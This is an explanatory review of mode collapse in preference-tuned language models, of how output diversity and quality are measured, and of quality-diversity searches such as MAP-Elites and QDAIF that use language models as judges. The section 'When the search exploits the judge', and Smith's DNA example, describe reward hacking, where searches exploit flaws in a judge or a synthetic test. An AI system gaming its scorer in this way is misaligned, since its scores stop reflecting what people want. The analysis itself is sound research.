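# Search for varied, high-quality outputs with model judges, and mode collapse in preference-tuned language models

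## What do diversity, quality and mode collapse mean for a language model?

A language model shows mode collapse when most of its answers to a prompt are the same few, although many others would be acceptable. Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another, and quality is how good each answer is on its own. All three matter when people want more than one answer from a model, for example when they use it to suggest story ideas, simulate survey respondents, produce training data for other models, or generate many candidates in an automated search that keeps the best.

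*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chat model that was asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" and each time gave the same joke, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. In another test, which asked for the name of a US state, 95% of answers were California, 4.8% were Texas and 0.2% were Ohio, which leaves none for the other 47 states.

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over all possible answers. If a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and gives the same joke each time, that joke probably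 has most of the probability.

Temperature reshapes the distribution at each draw. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the shares for the three states are the model's probabilities at T = 1. At T = 0.5, California rises to 99.7%. At T = 2, it falls to 79%, with Texas at 18% and Ohio at 4%. So even a high temperature leaves one state far ahead, and states that started with almost no probability stay rare. Temperature also acts on every token of a long answer, including those where only one continuation makes sense. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature for three Llama 3.1 models on programming tasks. Its measure of variety among usable programs was lower when the temperature was too high or too low.

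### How a chat model gets its distribution

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In an example from Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same words in two sentences and stops.

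Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Preference tuning works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the language model moves away from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

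A judge is a language model prompted to rate, compare or classify outputs. It needs no task-specific training and can replace human raters. A judged reward is a score from a judge or a reward model, while a verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation ends in the correct number. The distinction matters for diversity because the quality of some outputs, such as jokes, can't be checked mechanically.

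### One name for several kinds of sameness

Mode collapse is named after the mode of a distribution, which is its most probable value. Concentrating on one answer is harmless when only that answer is right, as when a model always gives 144 for 12 × 12. Whether a narrow distribution counts as collapse therefore depends on how many other answers would be acceptable, which for stories or opinions is partly a matter of judgement.

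Writers also use the term, and near-synonyms such as "homogenisation", for situations that need separate names:

- A model repeats itself on one prompt, as with the coffee joke.
- A model gives similar answers to different prompts. Its stories about a lighthouse, a divorce and a lost dog might all open at dawn with an ageing character on a familiar path.
- Different models agree with each other, so that a user who tires of one company's joke gets the same joke from a competitor.

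None of these kinds of sameness implies the others. A model could repeat one joke about coffee and one about trains, with nothing in common between them. Two models could each repeat a single coffee joke, but a different one. Which kind of sameness an experiment can find depends on which outputs it compares. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw 16 answers to each prompt, measure how much those 16 differ, and average over prompts. That procedure detects the repeated coffee joke, but it would miss the dawn openings if the stories for each prompt still varied among themselves.

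### Measuring wording and measuring meaning

Lexical diversity is variety in wording, and semantic diversity is variety in meaning. The oldest automatic measures are lexical. They divide the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n neighbouring words or tokens) by the total number of n-grams in the set. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide the number of distinct n-grams by V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N), where V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the total number of n-grams in the set. This denominator is the number of distinct items expected from a purely random draw.

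To measure how much answers differ in meaning, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. Mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure that converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, it uses the eigenvalues λ of the K × K similarity matrix divided by K. These add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of difference. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of their entropy. It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and K when they have nothing in common. A score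 of 3 means the set is as diverse as three completely dissimilar answers.

The lexical and semantic measures can disagree badly. Take four versions of the police joke:

- Coffee called the police after a mugging.
- Thieves mugged my espresso, so officers took its statement.
- Why did one latte phone 911? Somebody mugged it.
- "Which cup mugged you?" the detective asked a cappuccino.

They contain 30 two-word sequences, all different, so the lexical score is perfect, even though they are all essentially the same joke. Suppose an embedding model gives every pair of these versions a similarity of 0.9, and every pair of unrelated jokes a similarity of 0.3. The scores are then as follows.

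| Four outputs | Distinct two-word sequences | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke, copied four times | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One joke in four wordings | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Four unrelated jokes | near 1 | 0.70 | 3.6 |

Real models behave like the middle row. In the story-writing test of Karouzos and colleagues, the lexical score rose from 0.23 for the base version of Olmo 3, an open model family, to 0.80 for a version post-trained for reasoning, while the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only words would suggest that the model had kept its variety. Zhang and colleagues print bear stories that show the same pattern. In one, an old bear ambles through the morning mist on a path he has walked for fifteen years, and in the next sample she has walked it for twenty winters.

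### What the semantic measures miss

Mean pairwise distance can be the same for two sets of answers even when only one contains duplicates. Suppose one set of four answers contains two ideas, each appearing twice, with no similarity between them. In another set of four, every pair has a similarity of one third. Both sets have a mean distance of 0.67. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the set with duplicates and about 3.5 for the other, and this difference is closer to what most people would mean by variety.

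In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures for this kind of failure. They split diversity into variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). For the US states, variety is the number of states that appear, and balance is very poor when California makes up 95%. The team built series of datasets in which only one component increased, and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the field's most common measure, did well on simulated points, but on Wikipedia sentences its average correlation with the true order dropped to roughly half, and the team advises against using it. On the same sentences, the Vendi score averaged 0.77 and a graph-based entropy measure 0.88, but no measure responded to one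 component alone.

These rankings may not hold for studies of mode collapse, because the benchmark used sets of 10,000 single sentences, while those studies often compare at most a few dozen longer answers. The results also depend a good deal on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance captured variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. The Vendi score depends on the embedding model too. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same embeddings as their mean distance, and they point out that agreement between the two is expected and is not independent confirmation.

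The standard Vendi score also weights kinds of answer by how common they are, so a rare but interesting kind adds little. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it with an adjustable order q. Small values of q give rare items more influence, and an infinite q makes the score most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends reporting the score at both settings, alongside a measure of quality.

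Contradiction scores also measure differences in meaning, using an inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and average the two directions. They then subtract the mean over all pairs from 1. A result near 0 means that the answers entail each other, a result near 1 means that they are neutral, and a result above 1 means that they conflict on balance. The score can distinguish two essays that share a topic and vocabulary but take opposite sides, which embeddings may place close together. However, such classifiers learn from single sentences, so the team has to compare longer answers by pairing sentences in the same position, and two essays that make the same points in a different order could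 look unrelated. The method does not apply to program code. A high score is also ambiguous, as the team acknowledges, because it can come from a model that represents several real viewpoints or from one that is merely incoherent.

When outputs can be checked mechanically, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose two models each succeed on half of all single attempts. One always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@16 is still 50%. The other has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every problem, so its pass@16 is above 99.9%. The second model scores higher because its attempts at each problem vary. Karouzos and colleagues saw a milder case on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where one Olmo 3 model scored higher than another with a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%)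 but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because sixteen copies of one correct program count the same as sixteen different correct programs. It also can't be used for poems, which have no mechanical check for success.

### Why a diversity figure needs a quality figure

A string of random tokens is about as diverse as text can be, but it isn't useful. Similarly, a model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong in ten different ways scores as more diverse than one that gets it right ten times, but the extra variety doesn't help the user. Training that removes those errors lowers measured diversity and makes the model more useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all the outputs and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls in the first measurement but not in the second, the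 loss came from having fewer kinds of mistake.

Shypula and colleagues combine diversity and quality in a measure they call effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, this is the number of valid outputs that differ in meaning, divided by the number of samples. They applied it to 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned identical outputs on all the inputs.

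Suppose one model writes ten programs, of which three run and do three different things. Its effective semantic diversity is 0.3. Another model also writes ten, of which nine run and do five different things, so it scores 0.5. The second model has more duplicates among its working programs but still gives the user more to choose from. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Preference-tuned models tended to look less diverse than base models on embedding measures that ignored quality, but scored higher on effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs, they produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning.

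The reversal is partly due to how the score is defined. For most of their comparisons on code, the team used a pairwise version whose published formula counts a working program and a failing one as different. A model whose working programs all did the same thing would therefore score about 0.2 if a tenth of its programs ran and about 0.5 if half did. Some of the measured gain could come from reliability alone, so it helps to see the share of valid outputs and the diversity among them separately.

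For stories the team had no test inputs, so they asked a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and multiplied the results. Both parts of the score therefore depend on the same judge. Searches for many good solutions also need to combine quality with variety, and a common measure for them is the QD score, which adds up the quality of the best solution found of each kind.

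## How does quality-diversity search work when a language model is the judge?

Quality-diversity search sorts possible solutions into kinds and keeps the best one it finds of each kind, whereas most search algorithms look for a single best solution. It grew out of evolutionary computation, a field in which programs alter existing solutions and keep the results that do well. For years it suited only problems where a computer could measure both the quality and the kind of a solution, such as a robot's speed and weight. With a language model as the judge, it also works for stories and poems, because the model can estimate how good a text is and whether it belongs to a kind such as romance.

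### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose a simulated robot has to get out of a maze and is scored on how close to the exit it ends up. The search may settle on robots that head straight for the exit and stop at a wall, because every route around the wall starts by moving away from the exit.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, rewards a solution for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for progress toward a goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the usual measure of novelty, the average distance to a solution's nearest neighbours in a space of behaviours. In a maze, robots that reach new places score well even if they end up far from the exit. The same paper warns that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted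 domains, where there is always something new to find and most of it is useless.

Lehman and Stanley's next step, in 2011, was to let each solution also compete on performance, but only against the solutions that behaved most like it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, then replaced the changing set of neighbours with a fixed grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is still the usual starting point. The user chooses a quality measure and one or more descriptors, the traits along which solutions should vary, and divides each descriptor into bins. Every combination of bins is a cell, and the archive stores at most one solution per cell. After the program has filled some cells with random solutions, it repeats five steps:

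1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its solution as the parent.
2. Vary the parent to make a new solution.
3. Score the new solution's quality and measure its descriptors.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptors.
5. Store the new solution if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Some cells may stay empty. As Mouret and Clune note, either no solution of that kind exists, or the search failed to find one.

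MAP-Elites searches all the cells together instead of running a separate search for each, because solutions of one kind are often good starting points for another. Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns, using the networks' wiring cost and modularity as descriptors. They traced the ancestry of four of the final networks and found that the lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the grid. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm. It also found a better best network, even though the conventional algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as a preliminary draft and thought this task was especially prone to dead ends, so MAP-Elites' advantage in finding the best network may not carry over to easier problems.

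### A two-by-two archive by hand

For example, an archive for stories about a lighthouse keeper could use genre (romance or horror) and ending (happy or tragic) as descriptors, and score quality from 0 to 1. Five texts arrive in order.

| Text | Cell | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The keeper marries a captain she guided ashore | romance, happy | 0.6 | fills the cell | 0.6 |
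| 2. The keeper waits forty years for a drowned sailor | romance, tragic | 0.7 | fills the cell | 1.3 |
| 3. The keeper marries the man who mends her lamp | romance, happy | 0.5 | rejected, since text 1 scores higher | 1.3 |
| 4. Something climbs the stairs each night and finally takes the keeper | horror, tragic | 0.4 | fills the cell | 1.7 |
| 5. The noise on the stairs is a shy suitor, and the keeper marries him | romance, happy | 0.9 | replaces text 1 | 2.0 |

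The QD score is the sum of the qualities in the filled cells, here 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0 out of a possible 4. The search has not yet produced a horror story that ends happily, so that cell adds nothing. Text 5, the strongest story in the archive, is a variation of text 4, the weakest.

A search that kept only the four best texts would have discarded text 4. It would hold three happy romances and one sad one, for a QD score of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6.

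*GAE* (2026), which describes a system for evolving programs, points out that the QD score can never fall during a search, because only a better solution can replace an existing one. But the score combines progress from finding new kinds of text with progress from improving existing ones. Text 4 added 0.4 by being the first of its kind, and improving an existing story from 0.5 to 0.9 would have added the same amount. The score also depends on the grid. If the archive had ignored endings, the same five texts would have scored 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. QD scores are comparable only if they come from the same cells and the same scorer.

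### Replacing the measurements with a judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced a version of MAP-Elites, called QDAIF, in which language models do both the varying and the measuring.

The proposer, the model that writes new candidates, varies texts by few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes examples of what to write. QDAIF puts three texts from the archive into the prompt, each after a line such as "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The model then writes a fourth text, which tends to share traits with the three. To fill the archive at the start, the team wrote three examples by hand. For the vegetable opinions, one was in favour, one against, and one expressed no opinion.

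In the first experiments, the proposer was a 13-billion-parameter base model from Aleph Alpha. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, which the team had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

To get a quality score, QDAIF asks the judge a yes-or-no question and compares the log probabilities of the two answers, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest going to other words. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a quality of 0.90. The probabilities carry more information than the answer alone, since two stories that both get a "yes" can have different scores.

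The meaning of "quality" depends on the question given to the judge. For stories, the judge had to decide whether the text was a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, with good flow, an interesting plot and no repetition. For opinions, it only had to decide whether the text was about liking or disliking vegetables, and why, so a dull opinion could score as highly as a witty one.

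The descriptors work the same way. The judge labels an opinion "positive" or "negative", or a story "horror" or "romance", and the probability of one label relative to the other gives the text a score from 0 to 1. The team divided this range into 20 bins.

Equal bins were a problem because the judge's probabilities don't change evenly with the text. A mildly positive opinion might get 0.96 and a glowing one 0.999, which would put both in the last of 20 equal bins. The team therefore made the bins much narrower near 0 and 1. Fourteen of the 20 cover only the ranges from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.95 to 1, while two wide bins cover the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

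Unequal bins helped with opinions, where equal bins had left most texts at the two ends and a middle bin empty. For story genre, however, equal bins gave a significantly higher QD score. The judge's probabilities for horror and romance were apparently spread more evenly, so the narrow bins at the horror end held few good stories. Bin edges that suit one question can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same judge. The comparison is imperfect because the two QD scores are sums over different cells.

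### Opinions, stories and poems

The team ran QDAIF on four tasks: opinions sorted by sentiment, stories sorted by genre, stories sorted by ending, and stories sorted by both on a ten-by-ten grid. Each run had 2,000 iterations (the paper's list of settings gives 5,000 for the grid), and the team repeated every run with five random seeds. Four simpler methods served as baselines:

- a fixed prompt containing the three hand-written examples
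- the same prompt with the examples in shuffled order
- a random search, which added every new text to the pool of possible examples
- a quality-only search, which kept the 100 texts that the judge rated highest and drew its examples from them.

QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four baselines on every task. The quality-only search used the same judge and lacked only the archive, but it did not significantly beat the fixed prompts, which involve no search, and it often did worse than them on story genre. The team also read the quality-only search's texts in order and found that the early ones were varied, but later ones came to share phrases and a writing style as the scores rose.

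In a follow-up on the ten-by-ten grid, the team fine-tuned the proposer during the search on the best texts in the archive, hoping it would learn to write better ones. When they did this several times in a run, the best setting averaged 79 out of 100, compared with 84 without fine-tuning. They suspect the model overfitted to the archive until it could no longer produce texts new enough to be added.

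For poetry, the team used GPT-4 both to write the poems and to judge them. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 chose the closest genre and tone for each poem and rated its quality from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. To vary a poem, the team prompted GPT-4 to write a new one inspired by it, in a different genre and tone. Each method produced 200 poems in each of three runs.

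| Method | Mean QD score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an excellent poem, 200 times | 76 | 67–85 |
| Rewrite one seed poem, 200 times | 99 | 72–117 |
| QDAIF | 130 | 118–145 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of filled cells. If a typical stored poem was rated 8.5, a score of 76 would mean about 9 of the 25 cells were filled, and a score of 130 would mean about 15. So two hundred requests for an excellent poem may have produced fewer than ten of the 25 kinds.

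Rewriting a single poem raised the score, perhaps because the instruction to change the genre and tone moves GPT-4 away from those it usually produces. Choosing the poems to rewrite from an archive raised the score further, but QDAIF still left some cells empty, including limericks. A guided version, in which the prompt names a randomly chosen genre and tone for the rewritten poem, easily filled all 25 cells.

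However, a method with no archive did about as well as the guided search. It picked a genre and a tone at random and asked GPT-4 to write, say, a dark limerick of award-winning quality. Mouret and Clune had already written that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if one can move directly through the space of descriptors, because one could then try every cell. Robot designers can't do this, since nobody knows in advance which blueprint gives a robot of a certain height and weight, but a capable language model can usually write a poem of a requested kind.

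The archive may still help when the model is less reliable. With an older GPT-4 from April 2023, the guided search left three cells empty and the direct requests left more. The guided search also lets a writer start from a draft, since images from the parent poem carry over into its descendants. For example, the seed poem's green fields and grey sky became "verdant, somber seas" in a dark hymn.

These scores are for 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how many kinds of poem a current model would write unprompted. The comparison with direct requests has probably become more important since then, because better models are more likely to produce the kind of text the prompt names.

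### Do people agree with the judge?

In all these experiments, the judge that guides the search also computes the final score. QDAIF keeps the outputs that the judge rates highly in each cell, and its QD score is the sum of those ratings. The baselines don't use the descriptors while they run. The measure therefore favors QDAIF somewhat, and the results need a check that doesn't depend on the same judge.

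Six raters, made up of co-authors and selected colleagues, read samples from the opinion and story runs without knowing which method had produced them. For each method and task, they saw one set of five texts taken from cells spread along the axis, and two people read each text. They rated its quality from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one end of the axis, the other end, or neither. The human QD score is the sum of the average quality rating in each of the three categories, divided by 15, so a perfect set scores 1.

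| Human QD score | Fixed prompt | Shuffled prompt | Quality only | QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.750 | 0.617 |
| Stories by genre | 0.650 | 0.861 | 0.600 | 0.767 |
| Stories by ending | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.696 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

QDAIF averaged 0.772 and the fixed prompt 0.767, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on the underlying 15-point scale, so the two are effectively tied. People rated the fixed prompt's texts higher, at 4.13 against 3.90 for QDAIF's. The ranking of the methods changes completely from task to task, which is unsurprising because each figure rests on five texts. QDAIF was clearly best on story endings but fourth of the five methods on opinions, where the fixed prompt had a perfect score and the random search came last.

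The study is also a poor test of QDAIF's main advantage, because five texts in three categories are too few to show whether a method filled 12 of its 20 cells or all of them. A fixed prompt that happens to produce one good text in each category gets a perfect score. QDAIF had a large lead in the judge's scores, but it does not seem to have had a clear lead with human readers, at least in samples this small.

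The judge was better at sorting texts than at telling the methods apart. It agreed with a human rater on the category 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both human raters chose the same category, the judge matched them in 82% of cases, and in 95% if the category was one of the two at the ends. These figures are for three broad categories, so they don't establish that people could tell neighbouring bins apart.

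GPT-4 also made clear errors. It classed a three-line poem as a romantic sonnet and rated its quality 7 out of 10, although a sonnet has fourteen lines. The prompt had asked for the closest genre on the list, so GPT-4 had to assign each poem a genre even if none fit. The team found that its quality ratings for the same poem varied by at most one point between calls, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

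One small experiment included a check that did not depend on the judge. The team asked GPT-4 for programs that solve a single sorting problem, with readability and efficiency as the descriptors. QDAIF scored 47 out of 90 and repeated direct requests scored 43, and both filled six of nine cells, so the two were nearly equal by the judge's measure. But 95 of the 100 programs from direct requests used bubble sort, compared with 47 from QDAIF, whose other programs used four different methods. About the same number of programs passed the tests (77 for QDAIF and 78 for direct requests), so the extra variety came with almost no loss of correctness. QDAIF's prompt included a request for a different approach from the parent program, which may explain much of the gain.

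### When the search exploits the judge

People generally gave higher ratings to texts that the judge scored higher, but this relationship did not hold among texts scored between 0.995 and 1. The team suspects reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Some phrasings may raise the judge's probability of "yes" to nearly 1 without improving the text for a reader.

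MAP-Elites is vulnerable to such flaws because of its replacement rule. Suppose the judge's 0.9 for text 5 in the lighthouse archive was a mistake, and readers would have given the text only 0.5. The mistake removed a story worth 0.6 and raised the QD score by 0.3, although the archive got worse. Text 5 will stay, and can serve as a parent, until the judge gives another happy romance more than 0.9. Over thousands of iterations, the cells are likely to fill with the texts that the judge overrates most.

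Other results from the same paper fit this explanation. When the team started QDAIF without the hand-written examples, the judge's QD scores were roughly comparable, but the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average quality rating from 3.90 to 2.23. The texts contained stray titles and phrases copied from the prompt. In the opinion task, where the judge only checked the topic, such texts could still score highly. On story genre, increasing the proposer's size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the judge's QD score slightly, but human ratings rose from 3.43 to 4.03.

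The team got worse results when it replaced the judge with a cruder measure of quality, the embedding similarity between a text and the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The winning texts came to resemble that phrase. In all four versions of the search that the team compared, people rated the embedding-based sets lower in quality than the judge-based ones (1.7 against 3.2 in the standard version). So a language model is probably a better measure of quality than similarity to a description, even if it has flaws that a search can find.

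*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge's bias matters differently once an optimiser is attached to the judge. It cites earlier work in which models that repeatedly refined their own output began to exploit their own evaluator. The QDAIF team suggests using several judges, hoping they would have different blind spots. This would help less if the judges were similar models with the same preferences.

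### What later systems kept

Later systems still keep a grid and use a language model to write variations, but several have moved away from using a model to judge quality. OpenEvolve, a program-evolution system that *GAE* builds on, stores programs in a MAP-Elites grid and scores them with an evaluator that the user supplies, which can be a mechanical test. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to design the observations and rewards from which other programs learn. Its descriptors need no judge because they measure how many numbers are in a design's observations and how complex its reward formula is. With only 30 candidates per run, the search typically filled 15 to 20 cells.

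*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses the grid to evolve mathematics problems for training a model. A language model still assigns each problem to a category by its setting, such as professional or recreational, but the quality score comes from checkable answers. If the model in training solves a problem with probability p, the problem's score is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and it is 0 for problems it always or never solves. A problem with a wrong answer attached should rarely count as solved, so it gets a low score and tends to drop out.

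Röpke and colleagues also address two of the weaknesses described above. Their prompts name the category a new problem should belong to, much as with the guided poems. A flawed problem can become the parent of others, so they regularly replace the problems in some cells with clean ones from the original collection.

When quality can't be checked mechanically, the search still relies on a model judge. *AlphaContext* (2026) generates scenarios for creativity tests and stores them on a grid with three style descriptors, one of which ranges from personal daily life to public issues. A language model scores each scenario for coherence, relevance and engagement.

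### Variety only along the named axes

All of these systems search for variety only along the axes that someone has named, a limit the QDAIF team describes in its own work. If an archive is sorted by genre, the search does nothing to ensure that it includes both first-person and third-person stories, even if a writer would care about the difference. All three stories in the lighthouse archive could open at dawn with the same sentence, and the QD score would still be 2.0.

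Naming an axis can also distort what the search produces. When the team sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters. The judge was not asked about that interaction, so the search did not select for it.

Adding the missing axis helps. Searches that used both genre and ending as descriptors covered much more of the genre-and-ending grid than searches that used only one. But unless a system can learn or propose its own axes, someone has to think of each one beforehand, and each new axis multiplies the number of cells. Five descriptors with ten bins each make 100,000 cells, 50 times the number of texts in a run of 2,000 iterations.

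## What other ways are there to keep a judged search diverse?

A grid keeps a search varied only along the axes someone chose. Other designs get variety by keeping groups of candidates apart, by rejecting candidates that resemble stored ones, or by having people or models work out the axes. Which of several similar candidates survives also depends on whether the judge scores each candidate alone or picks the better of two.

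### Separate populations

A search that mostly picks high scorers as parents can get stuck on an early success, like the maze robots that stop at a wall. Island models guard against this by splitting the population into islands that evolve separately. A program competes only with others on its own island, so a method that scores poorly at first can survive on one island while an early success takes over another. The search occasionally copies good programs between islands, which is called migration. Frequent migration turns the islands back into one population, but without any migration, ideas from different islands can never combine.

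FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to evolve programs, draw on this scheme. FunSearch periodically clears the worst-performing islands and restarts them with programs from the surviving ones (Smith 2026, *The Little Scientist*). AlphaEvolve works on whole codebases instead of short fragments, and its program database borrows from both islands and MAP-Elites. Open systems such as OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve also combine the two.

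Islands need no descriptors, so they can preserve differences that nobody thought to name. But those differences arise by chance, so two islands can still arrive at the same method. This is more likely if a single model that strongly favors certain methods writes the programs for all of them.

Adding a grid to each island gives some protection. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this in a search for better ways to rank documents. One of its starting points was BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the words of a query, with more weight on rare words. The search used three islands, each with its own 12-by-12 grid. One axis was the length of a program's code, and the other was its edit distance from the rest of the population, which is how much text would have to change to turn one program into another. A new program stayed on its parent's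 island and competed for a cell there by the usual MAP-Elites rule. Every 20 steps, the top 15% of programs on each island migrated to neighbouring islands, and no program could migrate twice.

Both axes describe a program's text rather than what it does, so two programs that rank documents identically can occupy different cells just because one has longer code. The grids also had 432 cells in total, while the longer of the two runs had only 300 steps, so a program could probably often survive just by being the first in its cell.

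### Scores from running code

Most of these systems measure quality by running the program. RankEvolve's evaluator, for example, tests each candidate on 12 document collections. Its score gives a weight of 0.8 to recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results) and 0.2 to nDCG (how well the program orders the top ten).

A program can't raise its recall by sounding convincing, so this kind of search avoids the problem of phrasings that a judge overrates. But the test can still differ from what people want. Nian and colleagues found that nDCG sometimes fell at the steps where recall rose most, because the combined score was weighted so that the gain in recall outweighed the loss in nDCG. On the 12 collections used in the search, the best program descended from BM25 raised the combined score from 40.3 to 44.6. On 16 other collections, the score rose from 49.8 to 52.2,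 a little over half as much, so some of the improvement was probably specific to the test.

Smith reports a more serious failure in a search where a language model wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. The search scored the programs on 15 synthetic datasets. Smith later tested stored programs on 53 datasets with real genomic DNA, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one run, the real-data score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the synthetic datasets kept rising.

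The same thing happened without any evolution. Smith had the model write 114 programs independently and simulated picking the top scorer from random samples of them. Programs chosen from larger samples tended to do worse on the real data, because the highest scorer of the 114 had exploited the synthetic test. A second set of independent programs contained no such case and showed no decline. A mechanical score can therefore be exploited too, and a search that keeps only its top scorer then has no other program to use. An archive may still hold the programs from the middle of the run, which in Smith's tests did better on real data than the final ones.

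### Are islands needed if the feedback is informative?

Smith's paper also contains an argument against islands. The argument is that FunSearch needs separate populations because it receives only a single score for each program and has no guidance on where to look next. If the model were shown that a change helped on 40 test cases and hurt on 12, and that the 12 had something in common, it could form a hypothesis and aim its next change at them. Variety would then come from informed exploration, and islands would be unnecessary.

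*AdaEvolve* (2026) provides a partial test, because it combines islands with informed guidance. For each island, the system keeps a running average of squared relative improvements. If a new program raises an island's best score from 0.50 to 0.55, the relative improvement is 0.10 and its square is 0.01. The system gives more steps to islands with large recent gains, measured against the best score on any island. At regular intervals, each island sends its best programs to the next one in a ring. When the running average is at or below 0.02 on every island, the system starts a new island from a randomly chosen stored program. When progress stalls, a language model reads the scoring code, the best program and the failed attempts, and suggests different methods.

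The team tested the system with parts removed on two tasks. One was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and the other was to write a filter for a noisy signal. The figures are means of three runs, and higher is better.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Islands take equal turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
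| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No suggested methods | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the suggestions hurt performance most on both tasks, which fits the view that informed guidance matters more than how a search divides its population. But the versions with two or five islands did worse than the full system even though they kept the suggestions, so the arrangement of islands still mattered, at least in these runs.

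The table has no version with only one island, so it can't show whether multiple islands are necessary. Its signal-processing comparison is also uncertain. The table gives the full system a mean of 0.718, but in the paper's main results 0.718 is the best run and the mean is 0.698. Using 0.698, the full system's lead over five fixed islands would be 0.09, about the same as the standard deviation of the five-island runs (0.08). It is also unclear whether new islands caused the lead, because the one signal-processing run that the paper describes in detail reached 0.718 without starting any. Under the published rule, that run should have started some, since an island's average stays above 0.02 only if the island keeps improving by about 14% per step.

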